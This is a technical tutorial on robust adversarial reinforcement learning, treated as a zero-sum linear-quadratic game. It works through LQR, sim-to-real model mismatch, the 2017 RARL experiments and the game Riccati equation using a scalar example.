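# Robust adversarial reinforcement learning as a zero-sum linear-quadratic game

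## Linear-quadratic control and the problem of a wrong model

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a controller against a second learner that disturbs the system, so that the controller still works when the real system differs from the training model. In its simplest mathematical setting, which comes from control theory, the system is linear, the costs are quadratic, and the two learners play a game whose solution comes from one matrix equation. This game extends the linear-quadratic regulator, an older problem with no adversary. The solution to that problem is optimal for the model but can be poor, or useless, on the real machine.

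Control theory and reinforcement learning use different words for much the same objects, and Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) give a common vocabulary in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*. The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system's current condition. The control u, called an "action" in reinforcement learning, is whatever the controller can choose. The dynamics determine the next state from the current state and control, and a policy is a rule that picks a control for each state. The example they use throughout is a simulated running robot with six joints. For one joint, the state is the angle and its rate of change, and the control is the motor torque. A linear equation roughly describes the joint's motion, with a friction coefficient, a natural frequency, an inertia that determines how much a given torque accelerates the joint, and a remaining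 term for all nonlinear effects.

Every step also has a cost, typically for being away from the target and for the effort spent getting there, and the cost of a policy is the sum over time. Stability is a separate matter. Take the linear system

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

with target zero and a linear policy u = −Kx, where the matrix K is the gain. The state then follows x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t). It goes to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of A − BK have absolute value below 1, and a K with this property is a stabilising gain. If the state is a single number, the condition is just |A − BK| < 1.

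### Policies that fail outside the simulator

The nominal model is the model used to design or train the policy. Model mismatch is any difference between that model and the system on which the policy then runs. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real system, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given policy performs on the two. A policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap, and robust methods are designed to find such policies.

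Some of the mismatch comes from wrong parameter values. Mass, friction and inertia are hard to measure and drift with wear, and a policy that relies on wrong values overshoots or undershoots. Other errors are structural. For example, simulators commonly assume that a motor delivers torque instantly and in proportion to the command, but real motors lag. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking for mismatch by replaying the same commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses.

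A controller trained on a wrong model can fail completely on the real system. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained one walking policy for a four-legged robot with an idealised motor model that had no delay, and another with an analytical model built from the motor's own control code. On the real robot, neither policy could take a single step without falling. A policy trained with a neural network fitted to the motors' measured behaviour walked well and beat the robot's previous speed record by 25%. Delay is a recurring cause of such failures. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), which used a smaller four-legged robot, lists latency among the main causes of instability in feedback control and describes simulation-trained policies that begin to oscillate, then diverge and fail. The latency of that robot's locomotion controller was typically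 15 to 19 milliseconds. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports simulated tests of a pendulum policy on a moving board, with 500 episodes per setting. The success rate fell as the delay grew, and at 10 milliseconds it was between 71.8% and 97.4%, depending on how the board moved.

Building a better simulator worked for Hwangbo and colleagues, but it is not always enough. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) points out that soft ground takes a lot of computation to simulate, so training often uses rigid flat floors, and the resulting policies fail on carpet or grass. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, used no simulator and had a robot learn to play Atari games by moving a real joystick. When they moved the learned policies to a second robot of identical construction, the policies did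 worse in all six games. No single model fits two machines that differ, so it makes sense to look for policies that tolerate some model error. Current methods provide some of this tolerance. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, evaluated robust and standard algorithms over 273 perturbation settings and found that the robust ones did better on average, though both groups got markedly worse as the perturbations grew.

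### The linear-quadratic regulator

With neural networks and simulated robots it is hard to say exactly what a policy loses under a wrong model. In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) one can calculate it. The dynamics are the linear ones above, and the total cost is

Σ [ x(t)'Qx(t) + u(t)'Ru u(t) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where the prime marks a transpose. The designer picks the matrices Q, which prices distance from the target, and Ru, which prices effort. Both are positive definite here: any nonzero state and any nonzero control costs something.

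Write V(x) for the lowest total cost achievable from state x. If the starting state doubles, doubling every control doubles the whole trajectory and quadruples the cost, which suggests a quadratic V(x) = x'Px with some symmetric matrix P. To find P, look one step ahead. The best cost from x is the cost of the present step plus the best cost from wherever that step leads:

x'Px = min over u of [ x'Qx + u'Ru u + (Ax + Bu)'P(Ax + Bu) ]

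This is the Bellman equation, the basic recursion of dynamic programming. The bracket is quadratic in u, so setting its derivative to zero gives (Ru + B'PB)u = −B'PAx, that is, u = −Kx with

K = (Ru + B'PB)⁻¹B'PA

Putting this control back into the bracket leaves a quadratic in x on both sides, and since the two sides agree for every x, the matrices must agree:

P = Q + A'PA − A'PB(Ru + B'PB)⁻¹B'PA

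This is the algebraic Riccati equation. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) describes it as the Bellman equation restricted to quadratic functions. Under standard conditions (roughly, that some linear policy can stabilise the system), its positive definite solution gives the optimal cost and the optimal policy.

That policy is automatically stabilising. Along its trajectory, x'Px falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. This makes x'Px a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target whose decrease proves stability. Vernade and colleagues stress that the optimal policy is also stabilising, but this holds only for the model in the equation.

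A gain K that someone fixed in advance has a cost too. It is x'P_K x, where, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, set out, P_K solves a linear equation:

P_K = Q + K'Ru K + (A − BK)'P_K(A − BK)

The cost is finite only for a stabilising K. For other gains the equation may well still have a solution (in one dimension, a negative number), but that solution is not the cost. Hu and colleagues also treat the version with random noise. If independent noise with mean zero and covariance W enters at every step, the average cost per step is the trace of P_K W, and the optimal K is the same as without noise.

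### One system, solved without an adversary

A single scalar system serves as the example from here on. It comes from Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, who chose it to show how adversarial training can go wrong:

A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, Ru = 1, Rw = 2.0736

C and Rw belong to the adversary and are not used yet. Without control, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per step, so a deviation of 1 exceeds 143 after five steps. Because B is negative, a positive control pushes the state down, and the stabilising gains are negative. They satisfy |2.7 + 0.45K| < 1, which means K is between about −8.22 and −3.78.

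For scalars the Riccati equation simplifies to P = Q + A²P·Ru/(Ru + B²P). With these numbers it becomes

0.2025P² − 6.4925P − 1 = 0

One root is negative, so it cannot be a cost. The other is P ≈ 32.22, which gives K ≈ −5.2025 and a closed-loop factor A − BK ≈ 0.359. A deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.359, then 0.129, then 0.046.

Value iteration, a standard dynamic programming algorithm, reaches the same P. It starts from P = 0 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Riccati equation, giving 1, 7.06, 22.19, 30.45, 31.98, 32.18, and so on towards 32.22. The nth value is the optimal cost when only n steps count, and the sixth is within about 0.1% of the answer.

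Roughly 96% of the total cost is control effort, which is why the optimal policy does not cancel the deviation in one step. Setting K = −6 would do that, but the cost from a starting state of 1 would be 37 instead of 32.22.

### The same gain on a different system

If the true A is not 2.7, the controller still uses K = −5.2025, and the equation for P_K gives its actual cost. These calculations start from a state of 1 and change only A.

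| True A | Cost with K = −5.2025 | Cost with K = −6 | Lowest possible cost for that A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 28.16 | 40.66 | 24.71 |
| 2.7 | 32.22 | 37.00 | 32.22 |
| 3.0 | 49.60 | 40.66 | 40.63 |
| 3.3 | 348.38 | 57.81 | 49.94 |
| 3.4 | infinite | 72.55 | 53.24 |

Errors in A have asymmetric effects. If A is smaller than the designer thought, the system is easier to control and the cost falls. If A is larger, the cost rises slowly at first and then sharply, and beyond A ≈ 3.34 the policy no longer stabilises the system. The LQR calculation can't reveal this because it uses only one value of A. The cruder gain of −6 trades some nominal performance for robustness. Its cost is 15% higher on the nominal model, but it performs far better at A = 3.3.

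Changing the gain K cannot correct every model mismatch. For example, suppose a one-step delay makes the controller act on the previous state instead of the present one. With K = −5.2025, the dynamics become x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 2.341x(t−1), whose solutions oscillate and grow by a factor of about 1.53 per step, much like the failures in *Sim-to-Real*. No other K would stabilize the system, because the magnitude of BK would have to be both below 1 and above 1.7. A controller that stores its last control could handle the delay, but that is a different kind of policy.

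### Two ways to describe a possible error

To design a controller that tolerates errors in A, an engineer must specify which errors to expect. The engineer can let an opponent choose the error or bound how far the true model may be from the nominal one.

The first option needs a little game theory. In a zero-sum game a single number c settles the outcome for both players: one wants it low, the other high. Take a system that starts at 1 and runs for one step. The agent picks u, the adversary picks w, the next state is 1 + u + w, and

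c(u, w) = (1 + u + w)² + u² − 2w²

The last term is what the adversary pays for disturbing. With no disturbance the agent would pick u = −1/2 and pay 1/2. But the adversary's best answer to u = −1/2 is w = 1/2, which raises the cost to 3/4. At u = −2/3 and w = 1/3 the cost is 2/3, and neither player gains by moving alone. Such a pair is a saddle point, which in a zero-sum game is the same thing as a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, with stars on the equilibrium choices,

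c(u\*, w) ≤ c(u\*, w\*) ≤ c(u, w\*) for every u and w

Zhang and colleagues use this inequality with whole sequences of controls and disturbances in place of single numbers. The left half is the useful one for robustness because it guarantees that an agent who plays u\* = −2/3 has a cost of at most 2/3, whatever the adversary does. The tradeoff is that the agent's cost without a disturbance is 5/9 instead of 1/2. The existence of a saddle point always has to be proved, since some zero-sum games have none in fixed choices. In matching pennies, for example, whoever commits first loses.

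The second option needs a distance between models. Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap in the dynamics as an average divergence between the simulated and the real distribution of the next state, and leave the choice of divergence open. The usual choice in what follows is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For probability densities q and p,

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(y) log[ q(y)/p(y) ] dy

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and in general KL(q‖p) differs from KL(p‖q). For two Gaussians with means m and n and the same variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio is [(y − n)² − (y − m)²]/(2σ²). Under q, which has mean m, the first square averages σ² + (m − n)² and the second σ². So

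KL(q‖p) = (m − n)²/(2σ²)

A shift of one standard deviation gives 1/2, and a shift of two gives 2. Equal variances also make the divergence symmetric.

With Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to each step, the nominal model of the scalar system predicts a next state with mean 2.7x − 0.45u. If the true A is 3.0, the mean shifts by 0.3x, and the divergence is 0.045x²/σ². The same error in A is therefore very hard to detect near the target and easy to detect far from it. The divergence is quadratic in the shift, just as the adversary's penalty in the small game is quadratic in w.

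The LQR gain for the scalar system is K = −5.2025 if A is exactly 2.7. How should K change if A may be wrong?

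## The adversary as a second player in a linear system

Training a policy on many simulated systems with different masses and frictions is one way to prepare it for a wrong model. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), who introduced RARL in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, objected that nobody can list every way a simulator may differ from the real system. They proposed treating any such difference as an extra force on the body. High friction under a foot, for example, acts like a force at the contact point against the direction of motion. A policy that copes with the worst forces should then cope with the wrong friction too. To find these forces, they trained a second learner, the adversary, whose reward comes only from the agent's failure.

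The two learners play a zero-sum Markov game. At each step, both observe the same state and act simultaneously, so neither sees the other's current action. The next state depends on the current state and both actions, and a discount factor below 1 gives less weight to later rewards.

Both players start with random neural-network policies and train in turns. The agent improves its policy over several updates while the adversary's stays fixed, then the adversary improves while the agent's stays fixed, and the two keep alternating until neither policy changes much. The agent's update uses only the states, its own actions and its own rewards, so an ordinary single-player algorithm can train it by treating the adversary as part of the environment. Pinto and colleagues chose this scheme because computing the game's equilibrium at every iteration takes too much computation when actions are continuous.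 The scheme isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, and in linear systems it can fail badly.

The designer sets the adversary's strength by limiting the force it may apply. Pinto and colleagues link this limit to conditional value at risk, the average result over the worst few percent of cases. They argue that a stronger adversary makes the agent train on a worse percentile, but this is an analogy and they prove no theorem about it. They also warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the agent from doing the task.

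### The experiments of 2017

The tests used five simulated bodies from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning tasks. The baseline used the same learning algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), without an adversary. For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies from different random seeds. The rewards below are for the best policy of each kind, run without any disturbance.

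| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole on a cart | centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer, three links in a viscous fluid | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper, a single leg | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d, a flat two-legged walker | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

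RARL's best policy was 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, and about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 seeds, RARL did better on every task except the pendulum, where the two methods tied.

To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues trained the policies at one mass and ran them at others. The training masses were 4.89 for the pendulum, 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for both Hopper and Walker2d. They plotted reward against mass, and the RARL policies did clearly better than the baseline away from the training value. The same was true when friction changed, and when mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah. They left out Swimmer because neither change affects it much. In another test, they froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies did better there too, but they had trained against similar adversaries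 and the baseline policies hadn't.

The learned adversaries were easy to interpret. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay underneath.

The mass and friction results matter most because the adversary only applied forces during training and never changed a mass. But the only comparison was with training without disturbances, so the experiments can't show whether a trained adversary helps more than random forces would have.

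### An earlier version with a priced disturbance

The idea is older than RARL. Morimoto and Doya took it from H-infinity control, which designs for the worst disturbance, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (conference version 2000, journal version 2005). They trained three components: an actor that picks the control, a disturber that picks the disturbance, and a critic that estimates the value of each state. The agent earned a bonus proportional to the squared size of the disturbance it had to withstand, which in a zero-sum game is the same as penalizing the disturber by that amount. They used this penalty instead of a maximum force, and they note that the equations have no solution if it is too small.

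They first tried the method on a pendulum near its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear and H-infinity theory gives the exact answer. The learned value function converged to that answer, and the gains of the actor and the disturber nearly did. Learning started from a controller that already stabilised the pendulum.

The second task, swinging the pendulum up from below, is fully nonlinear. With the training pendulum (1 kg, friction coefficient 0.01), standard reinforcement learning needed fewer swings than the robust method. With a 3 kg pendulum and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the robust controller still swung it up and the standard one failed. This comparison uses only one altered pendulum, so it shows the effect but not how far it extends.

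### The linear-quadratic game

In the linear case both versions lead to the same kind of model. The LQR system gets one more term,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Cw(t)

and the cost of each step becomes x'Qx + u'Ru u − w'Rw w. The disturbance price Rw is a positive definite matrix, and a lower price means a stronger adversary. Zhang and colleagues present this linear-quadratic (LQ) game as an instance of RARL, and the elements correspond as follows.

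| | RARL | LQ game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | joint torques | control u |
| Adversary's action | forces on the body | disturbance w |
| Where the forces act | chosen points, such as the feet | matrix C |
| Objective | discounted reward | undiscounted quadratic cost |
| Limit on the adversary | largest allowed force | price Rw |
| Policies | neural networks | u = −Kx and w = −Lx |

Each column of C is the change in the next state caused by one kind of unit push. Hopper has an 11-dimensional state and its adversary pushes the foot in two directions, so in a linear model of Hopper, C would have 11 rows and two columns.

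In the running scalar example, C = −0.15 and B = −0.45, so a unit of disturbance moves the state a third as far as a unit of control. The adversary therefore needs three units of disturbance to match one unit of control. At Rw = 2.0736, the adversary's penalty for those three units is 9 × 2.0736 ≈ 18.7, while the agent's penalty for its one unit is 1.

Write J(u, w) for the total cost when u and w stand for whole sequences of controls and disturbances, averaged over a random starting state. The agent's problem is

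min over u of max over w of J(u, w)

where the maximum may be infinite. The saddle-point condition is the one from the one-step game, with J in place of c: J(u\*, w) ≤ J(u\*, w\*) ≤ J(u, w\*). Both players see the exact state x(t). The agent doesn't see w(t) before it chooses u(t). The adversary may use the whole history, but it has no knowledge of the future. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, add random noise to a similar game and let the adversary see even the current noise before it acts.

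Under standard conditions on the system and the price, a pair of linear policies attains the saddle point, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent's half of the pair also holds against nonlinear disturbances. One can therefore restrict the search to the gains K and L without losing anything. For a fixed pair that stabilises the system, the cost from x is x'P_KL x, where

P_KL = Q + K'Ru K − L'Rw L + (A − BK − CL)'P_KL(A − BK − CL)

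This equation extends the earlier one for the cost of a fixed gain with the penalty on the adversary's action and the adversary's effect on the dynamics. The best K and L come from a Riccati equation, as the best K did in the LQR.

### Why the disturbance needs a price

Suppose the adversary has no penalty on its force and no maximum force. The agent uses the LQR gain K = −5.2025 from a starting state of 1, and the adversary pushes once, at the first step, with w = −M. The next state is 0.359 + 0.15M. The agent's total cost grows without limit as M increases, from 139 for M = 10 to about 7,600 for M = 100 and about 728,000 for M = 1,000.

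The worst-case cost is infinite for every policy, because a large enough push can make the next state arbitrarily large whatever control the agent chooses. Even an agent that could see the push coming would need a control of M/3 to cancel it, which would add M²/9 to the cost. The minimax problem therefore can't rank policies. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, describe the same difficulty with neural policies, where an unregularised adversary can increase the objective arbitrarily by enlarging its disturbance. They instead train on the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance.

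With a penalty on the push, the adversary no longer benefits from making it very large. The push still adds roughly 0.725M² to the agent's cost when M is large (0.15² times the cost coefficient 32.22), but the adversary's penalty is 2.0736M². Its best single push is w ≈ −1.29, which raises the game's cost from 32.22 to about 34.4.

The adversary can win without limit if the penalty on its disturbance w is too small. A penalty coefficient on w² above 0.725 outweighs the damage from a single push, but a steady push does more damage. Under a constant w, the state settles where the controller and the push balance, at a distance of 0.234|w| from the target, and the agent then incurs a cost of about 1.54w² at every step. If the coefficient is below 1.54, the adversary makes a net gain at every step and the game's cost is infinite. At 2.0736, the penalty for a steady push exceeds the damage it does.

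The threshold also depends on the agent's gain. The gain K = −4.6 also stabilises the system, but a steady push drives the state further away, and the threshold penalty rises to 3.64. With a penalty of 2.0736, the adversary has no best response to this gain, because pushing harder always increases its payoff.

### Caps and prices

RARL caps the size of each push by the adversary, which makes it a different game from the linear-quadratic one. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that a capped adversary almost always does best at the maximum force. An adversary that is instead penalized for the size of its pushes, and follows a linear policy w = −Lx, pushes in proportion to the state, so its pushes fade as the state approaches the target, while the capped adversary keeps pushing at full force.

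A cap on the adversary's push is therefore incompatible with an undiscounted infinite sum of costs. In the scalar system with |w| ≤ 1, the adversary can always choose the sign of its push so that the next state lies at least 0.15 from the target. The cost of each step is then at least 0.0225, so the total is infinite whatever the agent does. A capped game needs a discount, a finite number of steps or an average cost per step.

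Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, solved the linear problem over a finite horizon with a cap on the disturbance at each step. The best policy is no longer linear. At every step the controller has to solve a convex optimisation problem for the current state, with a separate multiplier for each remaining step. They prefer this kind of cap for practical work because wind and sensor noise don't concentrate their energy at the most damaging moment.

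A cap on total energy is a closer relative of the price. Suppose that the adversary may choose any w whose squared size, summed over time, is at most E. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to charge λ per unit of energy and adjust λ until the adversary spends exactly E. This λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and in formulas

max over w with energy at most E of [cost] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λE + max over w of [cost − λ × energy] }

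The inner maximum on the right is the adversary's problem in the LQ game with Rw = λI, where I is the identity matrix. In general, the right-hand side might be larger than the left. Lee and colleagues use the fact that the two sides are equal when a quadratic function is maximized under a single quadratic constraint. They limit the adversary's average energy per step and find the matching λ by bisection. A larger λ makes the adversary use less energy, so they raise or lower λ until the energy matches the limit.

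A given penalty weight doesn't correspond to a single energy budget, however, because the energy the adversary uses also depends on the starting state. In the single-push example, with a penalty weight of 2.0736 and a starting state of 1, the adversary chose |w| ≈ 1.29, which has an energy of 1.65. From a starting state of 2, the push doubles and its energy rises to 6.62. Keeping the energy at 1.65 from there would require a penalty weight of 3.42.

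The multiplier for a fixed budget therefore depends on where the system starts. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) works out this dependence in full for finite horizons. Inside an ellipsoid around the target, the multiplier stays at its lowest admissible value and the best policy is linear, the same as in standard H-infinity control. Outside the ellipsoid, the multiplier grows with distance and the policy becomes nonlinear. The LQ game instead uses one fixed multiplier for all starting states, so its policy is linear everywhere, but the energy that the adversary uses grows with the square of the starting distance.

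### Discounting

The other mismatch between RARL and the LQ game is the discount, and it is easier to repair. If γ is the discount factor, multiply the state, the control and the disturbance at time t by γ^(t/2). The discounted cost of the original variables is then the undiscounted cost of the new ones, which follow

x(t+1) = √γ [Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Cw(t)]

Solving a discounted game is the same as solving an undiscounted one with A, B and C each multiplied by √γ. Discounting also adds a term to Morimoto and Doya's continuous-time equation for the linear pendulum.

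Discounting is equivalent to shrinking the system matrices, which makes the system look easier to stabilise than it is. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a policy under which the state grows by 0.3% per step still has a finite discounted cost, so a finite cost no longer proves stability. The penalty on the adversary's input w makes it possible to leave out the discount, which removes this problem.

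### What the disturbance can stand for

The simplest reading of w is an outside force that is independent of the state, such as a gust of wind. The game also allows w to depend on the state in any way, so w can represent model mismatch too.

The first source of disturbance is linearisation error. Gravity acts on Morimoto and Doya's pendulum with a torque of 9.8 sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright, and the linear model replaces this with 9.8θ. The difference acts as a disturbance on the linear model. It is about 0.0016 newton metres at 0.1 radians and about 1.55 at 1 radian, almost a thousand times larger.

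An error in A works the same way, except that it is linear. If the true matrix is A + D, the true system is the nominal one with Cw = Dx. In the scalar example, if the true A is 3.0, then D is 0.3 and w = −2x, an adversary with gain L = 2. If the true A is 3.3, then L = 4. An error in B gives a w proportional to the control, and a one-step delay gives w(t) = 3[u(t−1) − u(t)], which depends on the previous control as well as the current one.

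The game's cost subtracts a penalty for the adversary's disturbances, but an actual system has no such penalty, so the game's cost understates the controller's real cost. With K = −5.2025 and a true A of 3.0, the real cost is 49.60, as in the earlier table, and subtracting the penalty of 14.66 gives a game cost of 34.94. With a true A of 3.3, the real cost is 348.38, but the penalty is about 412, so the game's cost is −63. No sensible adversary would choose L = 4 under this penalty, but an actual system can still have A = 3.3.

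The form of the limit on the adversary also affects which errors it resembles. If the matrix A is wrong, the resulting disturbance is zero at the target, as is the disturbance from a penalized adversary that plays w = −Lx. A gust of wind can still push the system when it is at the target, so a cap describes it more naturally.

Finally, C limits what w can imitate. In one dimension, w can reproduce any Dx as long as C is nonzero. In higher dimensions, Cw = Dx has a solution for every x only if every column of D is a combination of the columns of C. A wrong torso mass changes how all of Hopper's joints accelerate, and a force on the foot can't in general reproduce that. When Pinto and colleagues changed the masses, they were therefore testing whether practice against some disturbances carries over to others that the adversary could not produce.

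## The Riccati equation that gives the value of the game

The LQR yielded to a quadratic guess and a look one step ahead, and the LQ game yields to the same method. Doubling the starting state and both players' actions still quadruples the cost. So suppose that the value of the game from state x, the total cost when both players play optimally, is x'Px for some symmetric matrix P. The one-step equation now contains both players:

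x'Px = min over u of max over w of [ x'Qx + u'Ru u − w'Rw w + (Ax + Bu + Cw)'P(Ax + Bu + Cw) ]

The calculation starts from the inside, with the adversary's best answer to each possible control.

### The adversary's best answer

Write y = Ax + Bu for the next state if there were no disturbance. The terms of the bracket that contain y or w are

y'Py + 2w'C'Py − w'(Rw − C'PC)w

Here Rw is what the adversary pays for a push, and C'PC is the later cost that the push causes by itself. If Rw − C'PC is positive definite, the payment is the larger of the two in every direction. The expression is then concave in w, with a single peak at

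w = (Rw − C'PC)⁻¹C'Py

If Rw − C'PC has a negative eigenvalue, the adversary can increase its payoff without bound by taking larger actions in the corresponding direction, so the maximum is infinite. The positivity condition rules this out by requiring Rw − C'PC to be positive definite.

At the peak, the three terms add up to y'P̃y, where

P̃ = P + PC(Rw − C'PC)⁻¹C'P

The added term is the adversary's gain from its best disturbance, minus the penalty on that disturbance. This net gain is never negative, so P̃ is at least as large as P.

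### The agent's best control

The agent is left with an ordinary minimisation:

min over u of [ x'Qx + u'Ru u + (Ax + Bu)'P̃(Ax + Bu) ]

This is the one-step LQR problem with P̃ in place of P, and the solution carries over:

K = (Ru + B'P̃B)⁻¹B'P̃A

P = Q + A'P̃A − A'P̃B(Ru + B'P̃B)⁻¹B'P̃A

Lee and colleagues state their solution in this form. The agent acts like an LQR controller that overestimates the cost-to-go from the next state, and the overestimate P̃ − P accounts for everything the adversary can do.

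A shorter form of the equation has no P̃ in it. Because Q is positive definite, P is too, so both have inverses. The standard identity for the inverse of a sum then gives P̃⁻¹ = P⁻¹ − C Rw⁻¹C', and the same identity turns the equation for P into P = Q + A'(P̃⁻¹ + B Ru⁻¹B')⁻¹A. Substituting the first result into the second gives

P = Q + A'P(I + (B Ru⁻¹B' − C Rw⁻¹C')P)⁻¹A

This is the game Riccati equation, or generalized algebraic Riccati equation. The players affect it only through the difference B Ru⁻¹B' − C Rw⁻¹C'. The term B Ru⁻¹B' describes how far the agent can move the state in each direction for a given control penalty, and C Rw⁻¹C' does the same for the adversary. Without the adversary's term, this is the LQR Riccati equation.

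Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, write the Riccati equation with the control and the disturbance stacked into one joint input, which acts through the matrix [B C] and has a cost matrix with Ru and −Rw on the diagonal. In this form the game looks like an LQR in which part of the input has a negative cost. The form is convenient for computation because software for Riccati equations often accepts such cost matrices, but the user still has to check the positivity condition.

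### Both gains

The quickest way to the gains is to set both derivatives of the bracket to zero at once. If x⁺ is the next state under optimal play, the two conditions are

Ru u = −B'Px⁺ and Rw w = C'Px⁺

Each player pushes until the marginal cost of its own action equals the marginal effect on the future cost. Putting both into the dynamics gives Λx⁺ = Ax, where Λ = I + (B Ru⁻¹B' − C Rw⁻¹C')P is the matrix that the game Riccati equation inverts. The closed-loop matrix A − BK − CL is therefore Λ⁻¹A, and the gains are

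K = Ru⁻¹B'PΛ⁻¹A

L = −Rw⁻¹C'PΛ⁻¹A

The minus sign in L comes only from the convention w = −Lx. The control and the disturbance are both linear in x, and the cost is quadratic in x, so the guess x'Px for the value was consistent.

### The scalar system with its adversary

For the running example, B²/Ru = 0.2025 and C²/Rw = 0.0225/2.0736 ≈ 0.01085. The difference is s ≈ 0.19165, and the game Riccati equation becomes P = 1 + 7.29P/(1 + sP), or

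0.19165P² − 6.48165P − 1 = 0

The negative root, about −0.154, can't be the value of this game, because the adversary can always choose not to push, and the cost is then positive. The other root is P ≈ 33.97. It satisfies the positivity condition, since 2.0736 − 0.0225 × 33.97 ≈ 1.309, and gives P̃ ≈ 53.81.

The gains are K\* = −5.4957 and L\* = 0.8834, which match those in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues that the example comes from. The LQR gain was −5.2025, so the agent now corrects deviations more strongly. From a state of 1, its control alone would bring the next state to 0.227. The adversary plays w = −0.8834, which moves the next state 0.133 further from the target, to 0.359. An adversary that always plays this way has the same effect on the state as a true A of about 2.83 instead of 2.7.

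Under the LQR gain without an adversary, the state was also multiplied by about 0.359 at each step. The two factors, 0.3589 and 0.3595, differ by only 0.0006. The closed-loop factor is 2.7/(1 + sP), and when an adversary lowers s, P rises by nearly the same proportion, so sP hardly changes.

When the state starts at 1, the agent's actual cost over the whole run is 35.83, of which 34.68 is control effort. Subtracting the penalty on the adversary's actions, which totals 1.86, gives the game's value of 33.97.

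### Who moves first

In the derivation the adversary chose w after seeing the agent's control u, but in the game neither player sees the other's current action. This makes no difference under the positivity condition. The bracket is convex in u, because Ru + B'PB is positive definite, and concave in w. A quadratic function of this kind has a saddle point, where neither player does better by knowing the other's action in advance.

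In the one-step game from earlier, with cost (1 + u + w)² + u² − 2w², the agent's best choice when it committed first was u = −2/3, and the cost was 2/3. If the adversary commits to w first, the agent's best reply is u = −(1 + w)/2, which leaves a cost of (1 + w)²/2 − 2w². The adversary maximises this at w = 1/3, and the cost is again 2/3.

If the penalty weight on the adversary's push w is lowered from 2 to 0.75, the cost depends on who commits first. If the agent does, the adversary can raise the cost without limit by pushing harder, because the damage grows like w² and the penalty only like 0.75w². If the adversary does, the agent can partly cancel the push, and the cost is (1 + w)²/2 − 0.75w², which has a maximum of 1.5 at w = 2. Because the two orders of moves give different values, the game has no saddle point.

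In matrix form, the version in which the agent sees the disturbance first needs only

Rw − C'PC + C'PB(Ru + B'PB)⁻¹B'PC

to be positive definite. This is weaker than the positivity condition, and the extra term is what the agent saves by reacting to the push.

The 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the corresponding result for the infinite-horizon game. If the positivity condition holds at the minimal solution P of the Riccati equation, then for every starting state x, the agent's smallest worst-case cost and the largest cost the adversary can guarantee both equal x'Px.

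### The game over a fixed number of steps

With an infinite horizon, the quadratic value was a guess that turned out to be consistent. Over N steps no guess is necessary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, set out this version, and they also let all the matrices change over time. With constant matrices, the recursion starts from the cost matrix of the final state, P(N) = Q_N, and works backwards:

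P(t) = Q + A'P(t+1)Λ(t)⁻¹A

where Λ(t) = I + (B Ru⁻¹B' − C Rw⁻¹C')P(t+1). Each step solves the one-step game above, with the next stage's matrix for the future cost. The positivity condition therefore has to hold at every stage: Rw − C'P(t+1)C must be positive definite for each t.

If it does, the game has a unique saddle point in feedback policies, with gains that now depend on t. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also note that if any of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, the agent's worst-case cost is unbounded. They call the condition "almost necessary" because this leaves out the borderline case of an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

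For the scalar example with no final cost, the values for one step, two steps and so on are

1, 7.12, 22.95, 31.99, 33.70, 33.94, 33.97, …

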